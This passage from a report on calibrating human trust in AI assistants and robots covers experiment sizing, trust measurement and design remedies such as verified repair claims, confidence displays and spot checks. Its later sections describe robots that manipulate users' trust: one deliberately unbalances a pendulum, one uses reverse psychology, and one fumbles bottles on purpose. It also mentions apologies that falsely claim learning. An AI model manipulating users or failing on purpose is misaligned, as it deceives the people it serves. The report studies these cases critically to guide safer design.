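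people per arm = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

The first bracket reflects the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary from person to person. The required number grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

| Rise in wrong advice followed | People per arm | People in four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | 1,531 | 6,124 |
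| 40% to 50% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 40% to 60% | 95 | 380 |
| 40% to 70% | 40 | 160 |

Testing whether feedback reduces the message's effect takes still more people. If the message raised overreliance by ten points without feedback and not at all with it, the test would need about 760 people in each of four groups.

Most studies in the field are far smaller. Heron and Lau's main analysis compared 10 people with 14, and the 2026 photograph experiment had about 27 in each of its four groups. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies with a median of 36 participants. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which the trust studies were larger, averaging about 113 people each (7,769 across 69 studies).

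A small sample is enough when the effect is very large. In an experiment in *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), 11 of 13 people opened a door for a robot that used body language and speech, compared with 1 of 13 for the basic version. But researchers often assume a large effect when they plan a study. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) based its sample size of 32 on an assumed medium-to-large effect. Many researchers don't report a sample-size calculation. In *Have I Got the Power?* (2022), Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues found one in only 5 of 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences.

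A study with 36 people split into two groups would detect a rise from 40% to 50% less than one time in ten. The observed difference would have to be about 32 percentage points to be statistically significant, more than three times the true 10-point difference. Bartlett and colleagues warn that significant results from small studies often exaggerate effects for this reason.

Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it might seem, because someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. With *m* planted errors and a correlation of *r* between one person's responses, the number becomes:

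people per arm = 385 × (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

Five errors and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it to about 170. This works best without feedback, because people who learn that one answer was wrong may treat the next with more suspicion.

Large online samples are feasible. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports more than 7,300 observations in each of three groups. Within each group, the researchers also randomly assigned people to identical versions and found no difference in trust between them. A company can run the same check before its main test, since a difference would suggest a fault in the random assignment.

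### What trust ratings can hide

Trust ratings help explain why people followed the advice, but their timing matters. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked 75 people's trust in an automated aid through 40 rounds of a memory test. In each round, people tried to pick the picture they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

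| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as two or three right ones raised it. So two errors in a row just before a rating could lower that rating by 7 to 10 points, enough to hide the effect of a message. The unchanged arms should get right and wrong answers in the same order, and the team should compare ratings given after the same question.

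The same error also reduced trust more when people gave up a right answer because of it than when they ignored it. People therefore judged the aid partly by how the error affected them.

Trust scores also depend on the questionnaire. People whose aid was right 90% of the time gave it an average of 82 after the last round, but 65 and 72 on two longer questionnaires straight afterwards. A company can compare scores between arms on the same questionnaire, but it can't take a score of 65 as a sign that people underestimate a 90% accurate aid.

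Averages can also hide which people changed their minds. After each trial in the three-task experiment, participants saw whether the AI had been right, then estimated its future accuracy from 0 to 100. On average, their estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule suggests. But *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates hadn't moved at all. The rest moved about 95% as far as the rule suggests.

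The second figure leaves out every trial on which people didn't respond, so it doesn't show that people who revise their estimates do so almost perfectly. An unchanged estimate is also ambiguous, because the person may have learned nothing, rounded to the nearest ten, or not bothered to move the slider for a small change. But people whose estimates never moved ended up an average of 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 for everyone else, although the two groups had started about equally far away.

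Suppose the assistant's message raises users' average estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 75%. Every user may have raised their estimate by five points, or a quarter may have raised theirs by 20 while the rest ignored the message. In the second case, a minority would be at much greater risk than the average suggests. The team should therefore report how many users changed their estimates and by how much.

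A change in overall behaviour can also come from a small share of people, since a rise from 40% to 50% could result from one person in ten changing their decision. Asking about attitudes to AI before the test would help to identify them. The robot study by Naderi and colleagues suggests these attitudes could matter, because optimists and pessimists responded differently to the same apology.

### What each result would mean

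The planted errors measure overreliance. The team should count underreliance across all the ordinary questions, where the assistant is as accurate as in normal use.

| Result | What it would mean for the three views |
|---|---|
| The empty display raises overreliance, with or without feedback | Supports the view that a responsive manner inflates trust. Seeing the results does not protect people. |
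| The empty display raises overreliance only without feedback | Manner inflates trust when people can't check the answers. When they can, they learn from the results. |
| The empty display has no effect, but people accept more right advice from the improved version | Supports the view that people treat visible improvement as evidence. |
| People reject so much right advice from the improved version that they would do better to follow it every time | **Shows undertrust.** Supports the view that people are too unforgiving of machines' errors. |
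| The empty display raises reliance in the first session, then lowers it below the no-change arm | Manner inflates trust at first, but people punish the broken promise. |
| The empty display lowers overreliance | Counts against the view that manner inflates trust. The message may have reminded people of earlier errors. |

Unearned trust and undertrust can occur together. Suppose the empty display makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow any answer, right or wrong. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, they would follow seven more right answers and three more wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a net gain of four correct answers, so they had trusted the assistant too little before. But the display would increase their trust just as much if the assistant were right only 40% of the time, and they would then lose two correct answers per 100.

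A test that finds no effect may have been too small to detect a harmful one. If 40% of people followed the wrong advice in both unchanged arms, with 385 people in each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. The company should therefore decide before the test how large a rise it would consider harmful, and recruit enough people to rule out a rise of that size.

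## Designs that bring trust into line with performance

When people follow a machine's wrong advice too readily, the most direct remedy is to tell them the correct answer after each decision. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, this made people much less willing to follow an assistant that had always been wrong. But the correct answer is often unknown when the user has to decide, so designers need other remedies too.

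### Claims of change that have passed a check

A machine's claim to have fixed a fault is informative only if the machine rarely makes it while the fault remains. Designers can make such false claims rare by blocking phrases such as "I have learned" until the repaired version has passed a test. The message should then state what changed, how long the change will last and what the test covered.

Suppose the cooking robot hands over mushrooms instead of sausage. A typical apology would be:

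- "I'm so sorry! I've learned from my mistake, and I'll do better next time."

If nobody has fixed the fault, the robot should say something like this:

- "I gave you mushrooms instead of sausage. I may confuse them again, so please check the next item against the recipe."

If a repair has passed a test, it can say more:

- "I gave you mushrooms instead of sausage. A technician has since updated my camera software, and I then told the two apart in 59 out of 59 trials. The update will stay in place until the next software release. Nobody has tested it on other ingredients."

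The test has to be long enough that an unrepaired robot would probably fail it. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a mistake is:

chance of a clean pass = (1 − error rate)ⁿ

A robot that is still wrong one time in six has a 16% chance of passing all ten trials, which is too high to justify a claim of repair. With 59 trials, a robot that is wrong 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing them all.

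There is some evidence that people respond well to this kind of proof. Besides the photographic evidence, Naderi and colleagues recommend providing a confidence score or a way for users to verify the result. They also found that people became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors. They suggest that after repeated errors, the robot should automatically ask for human confirmation or switch to a safer fallback.

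Developers who change a model after user feedback should also tell users about the change. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this so that users know when to adjust their expectations.

Testing takes time and money, and tests can miss what the user cares about. The coding agent, for example, passed 225 tests but put its work in the wrong place. The message should also be short, because extra length alone can raise people's confidence.

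### Cues when people rely on the wrong party

A machine can also prompt users when they seem to be relying on it too much. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Okamura and Yamada tested such prompts with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the road image themselves.

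The drone was right 90% of the time at first. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%, well below what people achieved on their own. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

Okamura and Yamada's software inferred trust from behaviour. Someone who chose the automatic inspection presumably expected the drone to do better than they would. The software counted that choice as a mistake if the person was the better inspector. It showed a cue when someone made this mistake at a checkpoint and had also made it at at least one of the previous two.

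| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who saw no cue barely changed their behaviour in the storm, although the indicator showed the drone's reliability falling sharply. The written warning nearly tripled the share of inspections done by hand. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the warning worked best because it referred to the user's choice, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

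Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, but the gain was about what the change in behaviour should have produced. People were right in about 88% of their own inspections during the storm, so accuracy should have been about 58% for the group that did 22% of inspections by hand and about 74% for the group that did 63%. The actual figures were 60% and 72%. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of this size. The written warning did significantly improve results on a different measure, which separates the ability to spot potholes from a general tendency to report them.

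This method works only if the system can determine when the user would do better. Okamura and Yamada knew this because they had set the drone's accuracy themselves. They also tested only excessive reliance, although the same comparison could trigger a cue when someone rejects a machine that is better than they are. Of the 194 people who joined the experiment, 78 steered the drone off the route and ran out of time, so the results describe only those who could fly it.

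Later systems try to predict whether a cue will help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one, Pred-RC, which estimates how likely a person is to rely on the machine if it shows a cue and uses the estimate to decide whether to show one. The paper also notes that constantly monitoring information can increase people's workload, which is a reason to show it selectively.

### Confidence displays

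A confidence display shows the user how likely each answer is to be right. If the display is accurate, about 80% of the answers marked "80% confident" are correct. Users can then accept the high-confidence answers and check the low-confidence ones, which they can't do with only an overall accuracy figure.

Studies of machines that display their confidence have had mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical AI that showed its confidence improved diagnoses more than AI that didn't. But according to *The Belief Update Gate*, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence displays can help people calibrate their trust without making the human and the machine more accurate together.

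Even an accurate confidence display may not override a person's general opinion of the machine. In *Adjust for Trust*, 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms, with help from a simulated assistant that gave an accurate confidence figure for every diagnosis. The doctors rated their trust in the assistant after each case. When they disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Some of the difference may reflect which doctors were more trusting, since levels of trust were not randomly assigned.

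A confidence display can also be wrong. The same paper tested an overconfident assistant that showed an average confidence of about 72% but was right only 64% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable confidence figures are harder to compute for language models than for older systems that predict a single label. Developers should therefore check the figures against real outcomes before showing them, and again after each update.

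Explanations do not reliably bring trust into line with performance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites studies in which they had no effect or even increased overreliance. They seem to help more when they show where the machine is likely to fail, according to work by Vasconcelos and colleagues summarised in *AI, Take the Wheel*.

### Lowering trust after a lucky success

A machine that guesses correctly looks competent, and the user has no reason to suspect luck. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose that a machine should lower the user's trust after a lucky success or an error that nobody has noticed. They call this trust dampening. The machine could express doubt, explain its limits, show its past record or ask for help. For example, a warehouse robot could say, "I picked the right box, but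 I couldn't read the label and had to guess."

The paper is theoretical and does not test the idea on people. A robot that commented only on its lucky successes would give users a distorted record. Suppose the robot picks the right box in 9 of 10 cases when it can read the label, and in 5 of 10 when it has to guess. It is right in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. A worker who disregards the five lucky picks but still counts the five unlucky ones sees 9 successes in 15 cases and concludes that the robot is right only 60% of the time.

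The robot can avoid this by saying that it is guessing before anyone knows the result. The worker then learns two accurate figures, 90% for readable labels and 50% for unreadable ones, and knows which boxes to check. De Visser and colleagues also discuss warnings before an expected failure, but acknowledge that a machine may lose trust over time if it gives them when nothing goes wrong.

Some researchers have considered robots that fail on purpose. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen and colleagues used data from people clearing a table with a robot to model how trust changes and when people step in. They then simulated a robot that would probably break a wine glass. When the simulated person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately fumbled plastic bottles first so that the person would take over before it reached for the glass.

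This strategy scored better than one that tried to maximise trust (an average of −1.36 against −1.65, where higher is better). But Chen and colleagues did not test the deliberate failures on real people, who would have learned something false from them, because the robot handled bottles well and the right lesson was to distrust it with glasses. If the robot instead said, "I usually drop wine glasses, so please take this one," people would learn that without doubting its ability with bottles.

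### Making people think before they accept advice

Another approach is to interrupt the habit of accepting advice without considering it. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates.

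A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements for the main source of carbohydrates in each meal, but it misidentified that source in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
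|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, although on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Per 100 meals, people with the forcing steps therefore gave about five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. This trade makes sense when following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, for example when a wrong drug could injure a patient but a rejected suggestion only means ordering another test.

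Participants found the designs with a forcing step more complex. Also, the better they did with an interface when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to like and trust it. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore pick the one whose users catch the fewest AI errors.

The forcing steps also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose the best complete replacement 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without one. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups got better at the simpler part of the task, identifying which ingredient to remove.

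During the 30-second wait, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, even though the suggestion was ready. A product can give people the same time to think without misleading them. It could show the message "Please make your own choice first. The suggestion will appear in 30 seconds."

### Help that depends on the user's trust

A forcing step delays everyone, including people who already trust the machine too little. *Adjust for Trust* tested help that varied with each person's trust in the assistant. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when someone rated their trust below 5 out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when they rated their trust above 8.

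In the experiment with a real language model, 60 people answered science questions, half of them with this adaptive help. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of the assistant's right answers with adaptive help and 65% without it. When trust was high, they followed 42% of its wrong answers with adaptive help and 56% without it. These rates count only questions where the person had first disagreed with the assistant. At these moments of low or high trust, people's final answers were correct 68% of the time with adaptive help and 58% without it.

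Giving the same explanations every time worked less well. In one version of the science task, constant supporting explanations led people with low trust to reject more correct answers, perhaps because they had seen too many persuasive explanations of wrong answers. Constant explanations also lowered the doctors' accuracy.

Another experiment used delays instead of reasons. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced overreliance. People with low trust waited ten seconds before seeing the advice. During the wait, they saw a message that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra work. The delay and message did not help them make better decisions.

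The main obstacle is measuring how much someone trusts the assistant. In the experiments, the researchers asked people to rate their trust after every question, which few users of a real product would tolerate. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, such as using the assistant's accuracy on the last five questions. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. The ratings may also miss changes in trust, since *The Belief Update Gate* found that people left most of their accuracy estimates unchanged after feedback.

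High trust is sometimes justified. Someone who rates their trust in an assistant at 9 out of 10 doesn't need a list of reasons to doubt it if the assistant is nearly always right. *Adjust for Trust* acknowledges this and suggests taking the assistant's accuracy into account, as Okamura and Yamada's method does.

### A plainer tone where mistakes are costly

A product that advises on medicines or money can leave out praise, sympathy and small talk around its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest reducing visual effects that make a system seem human, such as typing indicators and text that appears word by word.

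The best evidence for giving chatbots a plainer tone is Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Training chatbots to use a plainer tone could also reduce their errors, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to be warm made more of them.

But an assistant with a plain tone can still agree with users too readily. Sun and Wang's experiment suggested that users may be less suspicious of agreement without praise, so a developer who removes the compliments must also make the assistant less quick to agree. People may also trust a machine too much whatever its tone. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* lists the mere fact that a system is automated as one reason people trust it too much and too quickly.

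A companion robot that speaks plainly is somewhat less comforting, which matters to people who use one because they are lonely. The robot could speak warmly in conversation and switch to a plain tone when it answers a question about a prescription.

### Users who reject, resent or ignore the help

Any measure that makes people more cautious can also make them reject good advice. Designers should therefore track how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, and use the measure only where it prevents more harm than it causes. Removing a false claim that an assistant learns is a special case because, although it may also lower reliance on right answers, a company that wants people to rely on a good assistant can show them its real record.

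Annoyance is easier to reduce. A ten-second pause on each of 100 daily decisions takes almost 17 minutes, but a pause on only one in five takes just over three. People are also less likely to start ignoring prompts that appear selectively.

People may ignore a warning. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that tracks both an AI's performance and the user's trust in it. Participants did not revise their trust in 16 of the 25 instances when the AI's performance got worse. A fixed warning, shown every time the system detected a problem, had almost no observable effect by itself. The researchers chose when to give other kinds of help rather than randomizing it, so the study can't establish what would have worked better. But the result fits the drone experiment, in which people ignored a constant reliability display but responded to a specific warning about their choice.

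Frequent false alarms would give people a good reason to ignore warnings. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and a warning appears on 8 of these and on 18 of the 90 correct ones. More than two-thirds of the 26 warnings would then be false. Designers should therefore report how often warnings are right as well as how many errors they catch.

### Machines that exploit a user's trust

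A system that can estimate trust well enough to correct it could also use the estimate to influence people for other purposes. It might recommend an expensive product when the user is least likely to question it, or apologise only to users who would otherwise cancel.

Researchers have seen robots steer people in this way, even though no one programmed that specific behavior. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), people and a virtual robot balanced a pendulum together. The robot kept it upright whenever the person stopped helping. But a version of the robot that accounted for the person's trust deliberately unbalanced the pendulum, and people then did more of the work.

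*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) found a similar problem in simulation. If the robot assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it recommended, it learned to manipulate that person with its recommendations. Rewarding the robot for gaining trust could prevent this, but could also reward it for trust it didn't deserve.

A safer design restricts what the system may do with its estimate of a user's trust. The system could use the estimate to decide when to offer a true explanation or a pause, but never to make a false statement, fail on purpose or choose a moment to sell something. *Adjust for Trust* rejects any use that misrepresents what the AI believes, and recommends telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. An outside auditor could check compliance by comparing the system's answers to the same question from high-trust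 and low-trust users.

### Spot checks, updates and the EU AI Act

The hospital, employer or other organisation that operates a machine can check whether people's reliance on it changes over months of use. One way is to mix in occasional cases whose answers the organisation already knows, including some where the machine's advice is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend similar planted errors for controlled studies. Staff should know about the checks, and the operator must reveal each error before anyone acts on it. If staff follow the machine's advice in 40 of 100 cases where it is wrong, the operator can be fairly confident that the true rate is between about 30% and 50%.

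Operators should also compare how often people accept the machine's advice before and after each update. A change in this rate is worth investigating, but it can have opposite causes. If the machine is right 70% of the time, and users accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, they accept 75% of its advice overall. That rate would rise if the machine were right more often, but also if users accepted more of its wrong answers.

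| After the update | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Accuracy rises from 70% to 85% | 90% | 40% | 82.5% |
| Only the tone becomes warmer | 90% | 65% | 82.5% |

The rate at which people accept a machine's answers rises by the same amount whether the machine has improved or has only adopted a warmer, more persuasive tone. Spot checks of the answers can show which has happened, because people accept a larger share of the wrong answers only when the tone has changed.

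European law will also require some attention to overreliance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The law firm Kennedys listed Article 14 among the obligations affected by the Commission's 2025 proposal. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the final amendments are now in force, and the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.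 Many general chatbots and coding assistants fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 won't apply to them.

People in the drone experiment could see that the machine had become unreliable but kept using it, so awareness alone does not always change behaviour. An operator that wants to change behaviour should combine training with prompts at the moment of decision, and use spot checks to see whether the combination works.

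### Matching the remedy to the setting

The experiments don't show how the remedies rank by strength. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that results are often hard to compare because studies use such different methods and measures. The choice of remedy depends more on how much time the user has, how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone can check the answer. The table applies these criteria to four kinds of machine.

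| Setting | Main remedy | Reason | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evacuation robot** | Stop guiding after a detected navigation fault, and tell people to follow the exit signs | People have no time to weigh a confidence figure or wait through a pause | A false alarm removes a guide that was working |
| **Clinical adviser** | Ask for the doctor's own diagnosis first, then show the advice with a tested confidence figure; use known cases as spot checks | Doctors have some time, and a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm | Slower work, and some rejected advice that was right |
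| **Home companion** | Use a plain tone for health and money questions, and never use estimates of trust to sell anything | Users may be attached to the machine and unable to check its answers | Less comfort at moments when users may want it |
| **Coding agent** | Allow "fixed" only after a test of what the user asked for, and show the result and what the test left out | Software can often check the work before the user relies on it | Extra computing time, and false reassurance if the test is too narrow |
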